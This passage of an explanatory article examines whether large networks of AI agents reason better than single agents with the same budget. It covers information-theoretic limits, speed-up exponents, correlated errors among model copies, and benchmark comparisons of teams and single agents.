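The *Science* essay makes the stronger claim that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". The causal experiments used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the study reports only correlations, and its statistical model attributes somewhat more than a fifth of the effect on accuracy to conversational and social behaviour.

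### From one model's dialogue to a network

One set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produced every voice in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and one context window held them all. When the model generates an objection to an earlier step, the objection draws on the same text as the step did. Unlike these voices, agents in a network have to summarise information and decide what is worth posting, which is how the orchestrator came to miss the bagged salad.

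The study is therefore evidence that argument helps reasoning. It doesn't show that separate agents reason better than one, because Kim and colleagues never compared a model's internal dialogue with a team. One could even use their result to argue against networks. If a single model can hold the debate in its own context window, additional agents have to contribute something else to be worth adding. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the model's working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, and they recommend only that researchers explore more varied structures for groups of agents.

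Evans and colleagues could reply that, as they already argue, a reasoning model's working is a single conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, while effective groups also have specialists, hierarchy and several discussions running in parallel. One agent can't hold the regulator's 67 million tokens at once, but 500 agents can read different reports at the same time and question each other about them. They could add that the small model became more conversational when it was rewarded almost entirely for correct answers, which suggests that questioning and disagreement are useful in themselves and worth building into a network.

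This is a reasonable argument for trying such networks, but it doesn't show how well they will do. Each agent may already get most of the benefit of debate by reasoning alone. Copies of the same model also start with the same weights, and often the same text, so they may have less to disagree about than people do.

The historical argument has a similar gap. People had to organise partly because each person reads slowly, forgets and dies, but AI agents have different limits. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) also replies that human societies offer many examples of collective stupidity.

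### What could count against the view

If the view is right, groups of agents should solve problems that no member could solve alone, even with the whole group's budget. OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, may be an example. Laurence, in *OpenAI aurait résolu un problème mathématique vieux de 90 ans*, reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged nearly three million messages. Independent mathematicians had not yet verified the proof when the report appeared. Even a correct proof wouldn't confirm the view without a comparison to one agent with the same budget. That comparison is hard to make because, if all the agents worked throughout, one agent at the same pace would need about 100 years to do as much work. Researchers can more easily match budgets on smaller problems.

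The view also depends on the gains continuing as groups grow. Brown spoke of billions of AIs, and the *Science* essay refers to hundreds of billions and eventually trillions. If most of the benefit comes from the first ten or hundred agents, a civilisation of agents could still do a great deal of work, but it wouldn't be much more intelligent than a small team. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that gains on harder problems often do shrink very quickly.

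Shrinking gains can be hard to interpret, though. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The estimate is rough, but either explanation could also apply to a network that slows down as it grows. Testing groups of different sizes on the same problems would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

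People who hold this view can blame any failure on poor organisation, since they never claimed that every large group does well. To make their claim testable, they would have to specify an institution in advance and predict that the same agents, with the same budget, will do better in it than under a simpler arrangement.

If agents can have a cultural ratchet, a group that has worked in a field for months should leave behind notes, methods or tools that let new agents start where it stopped. Researchers could test this by giving those records to one new team but not to another, and setting both the same unsolved problem. If the two teams did equally well, the original group would have produced a lot of work without building anything like a civilisation.

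## The view that more agents mainly buy computation and speed

Ten agents working at once use about ten times as much computation as one agent working for the same length of time. If the ten do better, the reason may be the extra computation rather than their collaboration. A single model can also use more computation to produce better answers, by reasoning longer before it replies. Understanding AI suggests that large groups of agents may be another way to get better answers from more computation. Naam holds that additional agents mostly help to solve problems sooner, and do much less to make harder problems solvable.

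People who take this view can accept that a network reads and works far faster than any person, but they doubt it has much advantage over one agent with the same resources.

### Why messages can't improve on the evidence

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for preferring one agent. It compares an agent that has all the evidence (C) with a network that decides from messages (M) about that evidence. Y denotes the correct answer.

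1. The agents write their messages from the evidence, perhaps with some randomness, and have no other source. Someone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y by reading M.
2. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
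3. The network produces its final answer, A, from the messages alone, so by the same theorem I(Y; M) ≥ I(Y; A).

Suppose the regulator's file settles whether the drug causes tremors, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The file then carries one bit of information about the answer. A summary that gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right, carries only about 0.53 bits. People who read only that summary can be right at most 90 per cent of the time, however much they discuss it with each other.

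Tran and Kiela also prove that the lowest possible error rate when deciding from all the evidence is no higher than when deciding from the network's messages. An agent with all the evidence could write those messages itself and apply the network's decision rule to them, so it can be right at least as often as any network of this kind. It may do better if the messages left out something useful. In their experiments, single agents mostly matched or beat teams with the same number of reasoning tokens.

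### When one agent can't use all the evidence

The argument assumes that one agent can hold all the evidence and use it perfectly. The regulator's reports don't fit in one context window, so an agent working alone must decide from its notes. These notes are also messages, from the agent to itself. The inequality still implies that the full evidence is at least as informative as a team's messages, but it doesn't determine whether those messages are more informative than one agent's notes.

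A single agent may also make poor use of text that fits in its context window, as most models did in Bertsch and colleagues' counting tests. Tran and Kiela treat such an agent as working from a damaged copy of the evidence. They predict that its advantage over a team will shrink as the damage grows, and that a well-designed team may sometimes outperform it.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) shows that without a limit on how much an agent can read at once, one central reader would have at least as much information as any hierarchy. Layers of agents are therefore worthwhile only as a way around that limit. An orchestrator with a million-token window can read at most 2,000 summaries of 500 tokens each. If each summary comes from an agent that has read 2,000 summaries from agents below it, the network can have four million agents at the bottom, but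 it loses some information at each layer.

Liu and colleagues then ask whether a fixed budget is better used to run one agent for longer or to run more agents. In their model, adding agents is better if it improves performance faster than giving one agent more computation does, but only until the gains level off. They checked this result in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so it remains unclear how well it predicts the behaviour of real teams.

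The assumption also fails when agents have different private sources. Suppose a buyer's agent knows that its client will pay up to £100, and a seller's agent knows that its client will accept £80. Neither can tell from its own instructions whether a sale is possible, but if the buyer's agent offers £90, the seller's agent learns that one is. This is consistent with the inequality because neither agent had all the evidence at the start. A single agent that knew both limits would need no messages, but the clients have good reason not to reveal their limits to the same agent.

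The inequality also does not account for the work of finding an answer. The statement of a mathematical problem determines whether a claim is true, so in this sense it contains all the information anyone needs, but a proof may still take decades to find. Finding it depends on how much computation the proof takes and how well many agents can share the work.

### What a faster answer costs

Economists have long studied how much sooner a job gets done when more people work on it. They use a parameter, λ (lambda), for how well the work divides, and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter because people who work on the same thing get in each other's way. In its simplest form, the relation is

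speed-up = N^λ

where N is the number of workers. If λ is 1, a hundred workers finish a hundred times sooner. If λ is 0, they finish no sooner than one.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. He says this range is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. The table applies these values to a job that would take one agent 100 hours.

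| λ | Time with 100 agents | Speed-up | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 hours | 10 times | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 hours | 16 times | 630 |
| 0.7 | 4 hours | 25 times | 400 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 100 times | 100 |

When λ is 0.6, the group finishes 16 times sooner but uses about six times as many agent-hours. This increase in agent-hours grows with the size of the group. With 10,000 agents and the same λ, the job would finish about 250 times sooner and use 40 times as many agent-hours.

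Understanding AI gives Ord's range without the calculation behind it, so it is hard to tell which tasks the range covers. λ surely varies between tasks. Agents that each label separate reports hardly interfere with each other, while agents that look for one idea may all spend hours on the same dead end. A single λ also implies that each doubling of the group multiplies the speed by the same factor, which may stop being true in very large groups.

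Anthropic's results for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, which Understanding AI also describes, fit the view that large groups of agents mainly gain speed. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The largest improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten, however, so these results don't show that the first few agents add only speed.

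How fast a group does a job is also a separate question from how hard a job it can do. Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, like Ord's, multiplying the input always multiplies the output, but doubling the output takes four times the input at an exponent of 0.5 and 1,024 times at 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount, such as five points on a test. Returns can also be weaker than logarithmic and stop at a ceiling. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic or weaker returns in the ability to solve harder problems, though he would like more data. Both he and Ord could be right, since a group might finish familiar work 16 times sooner and still solve only a few problems that one agent couldn't.

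### The Navier–Stokes effort

The largest publicised effort of this kind is OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is to determine whether the equations for a fluid in three dimensions always have smooth solutions, or whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a flow can break down. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

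On 1 September 2026, OpenAI began running groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and several others, using an unreleased model that was still in training. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof of smoothness, and others versions that called for a disproof.

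Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. OpenAI's staff decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model with more training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof roughly 88 hours after the start. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

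OpenAI reports 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output for the Navier–Stokes work, or about 48,000 tokens per message. The agents therefore probably spent most of their output on their own reasoning. This fits the view that the network mainly supplied computation, although a few messages could have contained the decisive ideas.

OpenAI's account does not compare the 10,000 agents with a smaller group on the same problem. OpenAI's Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed that many. Understanding AI reports that he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

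If Ord's range applies to this model and problem at all, it suggests that a group of 1,000 would have needed roughly 12 to 18 days instead of just under four, and between a third and half as many agent-hours. One agent would have needed roughly one to six years, much less than the group's total of about 100 agent-years, because at these values of λ most of the group's work is duplicated or wasted. The one-agent estimate also assumes that an agent with a limited context window could keep track of years of its own work, which nobody has shown.

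Brown's 10 per cent is an informed judgement, not a measurement. If the proof needed both a very strong model and a lot of parallel work, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. The staff also contributed by choosing the target and passing ideas between groups. OpenAI could learn more by giving 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents the same model and starting material, and letting the smaller groups run for longer.

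OpenAI reports that it checked the proof itself, using another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, which spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and verifying it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that OpenAI published the Lean version, so outside mathematicians can examine it. They also have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the problem the Clay Institute posed. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, presented the problem as solved, while Smithsonian Magazine described a claim that the company said it had verified. Neither article establishes that independent mathematicians have confirmed the proof, so it is safest to call the result a claimed solution with a published, machine-checked proof.

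### When speed becomes capability

A faster group can become more capable if it builds on its own results. The Navier–Stokes effort may be a small example, since the agents that found the proof started from a result other agents had reached only days earlier. AI research could be a much larger example. Understanding AI points out that agents running experiments on how to improve AI make the next model more intelligent without becoming more intelligent themselves. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it begins to automate AI research. He defends this forecast in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

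The speed-up from adding agents depends partly on the steps they can't shorten. Suppose a round of AI research takes twelve weeks, eight to write code and analyse results and four to run the experiments. If 100 agents do the first part 16 times faster, the round takes four and a half weeks. Even with unlimited agents it would take four weeks, so research could go at most three times as fast unless the experiments also became quicker. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research soon, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold one.

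Forecasts of runaway progress often assume that additional researchers are more productive than Ord's range suggests. Naam cites a model by Eth and Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and one by Chan and colleagues in which doubling the research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. At Ord's values, doubling the group makes it only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. At OpenAI, according to Naam, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. More activity by agents evidently produces far less than a proportional increase in research, though counting experiments doesn't measure whether they got better.

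Understanding AI gives a reason to expect more from teams of agents. Scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way, and AI research often involves such tasks. Developers have also only recently begun to train agents to work together, so λ may rise.

None of this requires the group to be more intelligent than its members. If 10,000 agents help produce a better model in a month instead of a year, anyone who runs a single copy of that model also benefits.

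## The view that many copies of one model are not a crowd

The network scientist Petter Holme admires James Evans's research but finds the *Science* essay's analogy with human societies hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points to the collective stupidity of human societies as well as their collective intelligence. He takes the diminishing returns on investment in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale.

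Holme then asks what would follow if the two forces now balanced each other. In the past, collective intelligence was the stronger force, and it produced the knowledge that developers have fed into AI. If it no longer is, people and agents may not get much further. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, but he would like researchers to find out. He would also like them to stop arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits he has just used one.

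Some researchers think groups of AI agents might lack the variety of experience and knowledge found in human groups. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consensus is Not Verification* that human crowds can be wise because individuals draw on different experiences and sources, so their mistakes are at most weakly related. Language models learn from overlapping text and are trained towards similar goals, and copies of one model share all of their training.

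Suppose the medicines regulator's 500 agents run on one model, whose training text mostly describes a slight tremor as a normal sign of ageing. Any agent that finds a tremor in a report will tend to dismiss it, so asking several agents for an opinion adds little to asking one. Among 500 doctors, a few would probably have treated patients whose tremor came from a drug.

Farrell, Gopnik, Evans and colleagues hold a related view. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models are a technology like writing or print, which gives people access to information that others have accumulated, rather than primarily agents. If so, a second copy of a model is rather like a second copy of an encyclopedia, which lets two people use it at once but adds no new entries.

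Variety matters for finding solutions as well as for judging them. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, describes a cook whose squash soup tastes bland. She reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If she had arranged her spices by colour, she might have found cinnamon. People also arrange problems differently in their minds, so they find different solutions. Page traces these differences to their training, practice and life experience.

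Page and the economist Lu Hong proved that a random group will almost always do better than a group of the best individuals if the problem is hard, everyone in a large pool is competent, and the groups are not too small. The theorem also requires that, for every solution except the best one, somebody in the pool can find an improvement. Copies of one model are likely to fail this condition, because they tend to get stuck on the same solutions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the mathematics obscures a trivial fact. Requiring that somebody can always find an improvement does assume much of what the theorem is supposed to show, so the theorem is a weak argument for choosing diversity over ability, though it is still useful for showing what copies lack.

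### How different guesses cancel out

When a group estimates a number, an equation relates its accuracy to the differences among its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and their mean. Each guess's error is its difference from the group's mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group gives the equation, because the differences from the mean add up to zero and the cross term disappears.

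Suppose the true value is 100 and two groups of three make these guesses:

| Guesses | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 110, 112, 114 | 112 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |

The second group's members are individually more accurate, with errors of 10, 12 and 14 compared with 20, 10 and 25 in the first group. But they all guess too high, so averaging hardly helps, and their average is off by 12. In the first group, one low guess offsets two high ones, and the average is off by only 5.

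Page calls the equation the Diversity Prediction Theorem. He applies it to a contest that the statistician Francis Galton studied, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. In his figures, the average squared error is 2,956.0 and the variance is 2,955.4, so the squared error of the average guess is 0.6. A typical guess was therefore off by about 54 pounds, while the average of the guesses was off by less than one pound.

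The equation holds for any group. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that using the average is always at least as good, in expectation, as picking one guess at random, and that this also holds for many other measures of error. This doesn't mean a group should seek variety for its own sake, because wilder guesses increase both terms on the right-hand side. If the guess of 125 in the first group became 155, the variance would rise from 350 to 950, but the squared error of the average would also rise, from 25 to 225. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* notes that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the equation.

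Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from spread among the guesses. He expects human crowds to have more of this useful diversity because their members' backgrounds and expertise vary much more.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

An opinion pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for such cases in 1965, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of agents. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two agents across many questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The effective number of agents is how many fully independent agents would supply as much evidence as the group does. If every pair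 is equally correlated, a group of n agents has an effective number of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 100 agents count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. No number of further agents takes the figure above 1/ρ.

| Agents | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit | 20 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes 1,000 agents equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten AI judges with a measured average correlation of 0.21 supply about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

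The limit exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that the agents don't share. Suppose one agent's squared error averages 30, of which 9 comes from mistakes that all the agents make and 21 from its own random variation. Then ρ is 9/30, or 0.3. An average over 100 agents has a squared error of 9 + 21/100 = 9.21, and adding more agents can't bring it below 9.

The effective number can rise even when the group's answers don't improve. If the agents became more erratic and their random variation doubled to 42, ρ would fall to about 0.18 and 100 agents would count as 5.4, but the error of their average would rise slightly, to 9.42. To tell whether a change has made the agents usefully different, a designer therefore has to check whether the shared error fell or the group's answers improved.

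### What random sampling can vary

Copies of one model don't always give the same answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. *Building a Distributed AI Network of Diverse, Emergent Intelligences* (2025) lists ten names that a model produced from the same text. Nine began with P, such as Percy, Patrick and Pete. At a temperature of 2.0, the model also produced Alexander and Robert.

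Sampling can therefore change an agent's wording, the approach it tries first, and whether it makes a calculation error. A small early difference can lead to a very different line of reasoning. But sampling doesn't change the weights, the text the model was trained on, or the documents the agent has received. If the model never learned that a drug can cause tremors, a higher temperature will occasionally produce the right answer by luck, along with more wrong ones.

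Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five models the same questions 25 times at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The most common answer differed between the two settings in only 2.9 per cent of cases. They conclude that further samples explore "surface variation rather than distinct hypotheses". The result shows that a higher temperature seldom changes the decision of a group of copies, but it is weaker evidence that the individual answers were alike, since a model that answers yes 80 per cent of the time will produce a majority for yes in nearly every batch of 25.

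Estimates of quantities show more directly what the copies share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error of each estimate into three parts:

- the model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low
- an error specific to the question, which all of the model's answers to it share
- a remainder that varies from one answer to the next

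Averaging a model's answers to a question reduces only the error that varies from one answer to the next. If the true number is 1,000 and the model's guesses centre on 3,000, more guesses bring the average closer to 3,000. In tests of 15 mostly small models, the error a model repeated on a given question accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in a typical model's errors. Copies can help more where the answers vary more, and *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) found smaller errors after combining several answers from one model.

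In their paper on the Ringelmann effect, Bertalanič and Fortuna treat separate samples of a model as uncorrelated by construction. This is right for any single question, because knowing that one copy guessed above the model's usual answer doesn't help to predict the next copy's guess. Across many questions, though, the copies are wrong on the same ones and in the same direction. In terms of Condorcet's theorem, the votes on one question can be independent even when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

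People show a weaker version of the same problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research by Vul and Pashler, who found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps, but less than averaging different people's. Herzog and Hertwig got a larger gain when they asked people to reconsider from a different premise, which suggests that one person can produce some useful variety when prompted.

### Making the copies differ

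Someone who favours large networks can accept all of this and reply that the agents don't have to be identical copies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a designer can vary: the underlying model, the agent's instructions or persona, its sampling settings, and its tools. A designer can also give agents different documents, or let them build up different notes from earlier work.

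Yang and colleagues count "effective channels" instead of agents. Agents that reason in nearly the same way count together as one channel. In their simplified model, each channel has the same chance, α, of supplying a missing piece of evidence, so K channels leave at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty. If α is 0.3, ten channels leave at most 3 per cent of the uncertainty, while a hundred agents that form one channel could leave up to 70 per cent.

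Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give a philosophical version of the reply. They agree that groups need diversity, but argue that its benefits don't depend on anything specifically human. One of their examples is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. Early studies favoured excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis, but a few kept working on it and turned out to be right. Thirty copies of one model might all have dropped it after reading the 1954 study, but a designer could instruct three of them to keep pursuing it without giving them different life histories. Singer and Garzino Demo add that current multi-agent systems don't yet fully provide this kind of diversity.

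Some of these changes seem likely to help more than others. Giving agents different sources helps because an agent that has read twenty of the regulator's reports knows things the other 499 don't, even if they all run on the same model. Different histories help in a similar way, since an agent with a month of notes on dosage can contribute something a fresh copy can't. Tools can bring in evidence from outside the model, such as the result of a statistical test. But the agents still interpret their evidence with the same weights, so a model that tends to dismiss tremors may dismiss them whichever reports it reads.

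Giving an agent a role adds no facts. An agent playing a neurologist can use only the neurology that every copy has learned, whereas a real neurologist has also examined patients. The role may still lead the agent to look for something the others would overlook, much as a new premise helped the people in Herzog and Hertwig's study.

Using different models gives the agents different weights. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports that groups of three different models gained from deliberating, while groups of clones did not. The diversity equation shows how even a less accurate model can help. Suppose an agent from another model, which guesses 80, replaces the agent that guessed 114 in the second group. The new agent's error is 20 instead of 14, but the group's average moves from 112 to 100.7. To help regularly, though, the new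 model has to make different mistakes on many questions, and models from different companies may have learned the same misconceptions from the same text.

Human crowds also fall short of the ideal, because people share schools, newspapers and professional habits. Douven cites large analyses of professional forecasts in which a simple average was often only modestly better than a forecaster chosen at random. AI may reduce the variety further. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that if many people consult the same three to five models before deciding, their errors will start to resemble the models' errors.

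## Does a team of agents beat one agent given the same resources?

Researchers who give a team and a single agent the same resources have reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from how they let the single agent use its resources. It can think for longer before it answers, make many attempts and vote on them, or keep working for hours, and how much each option helps depends on the task. The result also depends on which resource the researchers match.

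### Equal thinking on questions that need several facts

Tran and Kiela argue that a network's messages can't improve on the evidence behind them. They tested single agents and teams on two sets of multi-hop questions, which take several facts, each needed to look up the next. For example, finding the opening date of the university that a film's composer attended requires identifying the composer, then the university. One set contained only four-step questions.

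A single agent and five kinds of team each had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Each team had to divide its tokens among its members. The teams were made up of workers who took the steps in order, workers with separate subtasks, workers with different roles, two debaters, or independent workers with a judge who picked the best answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four models and both sets of questions.

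| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best of the five team designs | Independent workers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. The single agent's lead peaks at three points with 1,000 tokens and nearly disappears by 10,000. Splitting a small token budget among several agents probably leaves each with too few tokens to reason with, which would explain why the teams catch up as the budget grows.

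Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception to the averages. With it, debate beat the ordinary single agent on the four-step questions at every allowance from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the ordinary single agent 41.9, though a single agent told to consider ambiguities first scored 45.5.

The agents often used far fewer tokens than they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 tokens of visible thinking, depending on which of the two systems got the question right. The team that worked in steps averaged between 483 and 565, so the single agent did better with about half as much visible thinking.

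Tran and Kiela also compared the two systems' written reasoning on 1,175 four-step questions. Only the single agent got 124 of them right, and only the team got another 72 right. The team had considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates on those 72. On the other 124, it tended to wander from the question, and in 23 cases it wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply.

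To test their prediction that damaged text would shrink the single agent's advantage, they replaced some tokens with random ones. With 30 per cent replaced, the single agent still led, but with 70 per cent the team was clearly ahead. Masking tokens with a symbol had a similar effect, while deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team a clear lead. The result supports the prediction, but few real documents are that badly garbled, so it doesn't show that a team would help with ordinary ones.

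### Equal calls while improving the instructions

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent, matching the number of model calls. In the team, a planner sets a sub-goal, an executor acts, and a critic offers a correction when the executor gets stuck. All three ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. An automatic search rewrote the agents' instructions to improve their results, and it could use as many calls for the team as for an executor working alone.

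They then tested both on 134 household tasks in a simulated home, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The executor alone completed 65.7 per cent of the tasks before the search and 75.4 per cent after it. The team completed 76.9 per cent, only two more tasks than the executor after the search, and this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80). On a simulated shopping site, the team scored 18.5 out of 100 and the single agent 24.5, but this difference could also be chance.

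The team and the single agent used equal resources only during the search, despite the paper's title. In the household test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. The extra calls favour the team, which strengthens the finding that the extra roles weren't worth the resources they used. A test of 134 tasks could still miss a benefit of a few percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that the search, which had to divide its calls among three roles, found no useful instructions for the planner or the critic and left both sets empty. The study therefore compares a tuned executor alone with a tuned executor and two untuned helpers. Dylan and colleagues also let the team's search use two to three times as many calls, and the team then tied with the single agent at 73.9 per cent. They suspect that a model this small can't learn distinct roles from instructions alone,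 which leaves open what a stronger model would do.

### Equal computing time on exam questions

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They matched estimated computing time, which includes the time needed to move a model's weights out of memory as well as the calculations themselves. Their main test used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. One answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3 per cent of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computing time, the best results were:

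- 68.7 per cent for a vote over repeated answers
- 70.0 per cent for a debate
- 71.4 per cent for a mixture-of-agents, in which layers of agents rewrite earlier proposals

When the model repeatedly revised its own answer instead, it did worse than when it answered only once. Wunderlich and colleagues report the same general advantage for teams on BBH, a second set of reasoning tasks.

The margins are small. A score near 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain whether debate or mixture-of-agents scored higher. Each score is also the best of several configurations, and the team methods had more settings to vary than the vote did.

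Wunderlich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which debate did no better on school mathematics problems than a vote with the same number of answers. They point out that the study tried only three agents and two rounds, on a narrow range of problems. Easy questions may also leave too little room for improvement. In their own tests, extra computing time raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones, although these figures average over all the methods, including the vote.

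The disagreement with Tran and Kiela is smaller than it looks. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, so the single agent could only answer repeatedly or revise its answer. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent used its whole allowance on one line of thought, and the design closest to repeated answers did worst at most allowance sizes. Both studies are consistent with the view that exchanging reasons works better than voting, and that one model thinking at length can do about as well as the exchange.

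Larger teams don't always do better, even when they are allowed more computation. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a model take turns discussing questions for three rounds. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy usually rose and then fell as the group grew. With much smaller models, groups did not consistently beat one copy. To test whether long transcripts caused the decline, they padded every discussion to the same length. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. But each figure is based on only 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

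### Ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 tasks that take hours and that a verifier can score. They include writing fast programs for graphics processors, filling gaps in a machine-checked proof and locating a source of groundwater pollution from readings at wells. Most agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours, or six hours on one task.

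They compared three ways to use 100 agents. All 100 could work separately, they could form ten teams of ten, or they could form one team of 100. Each team was flat and shared a forum, and the verifier kept the best result from any agent or team. The ten teams of ten beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. These are seven of them, each on its own scale:

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Difference |
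|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof (Carleson) | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% |
| Graphics processor program (KDA) | 11.8 | 16.5 | +40% |
| Groundwater pollution (Borden) | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% |
| Graph node classification | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% |
| Underground density from gravity data (Dabic) | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% |
| Advertisement placement | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% |
| Graphics processor program (Kimi-Linear) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% |

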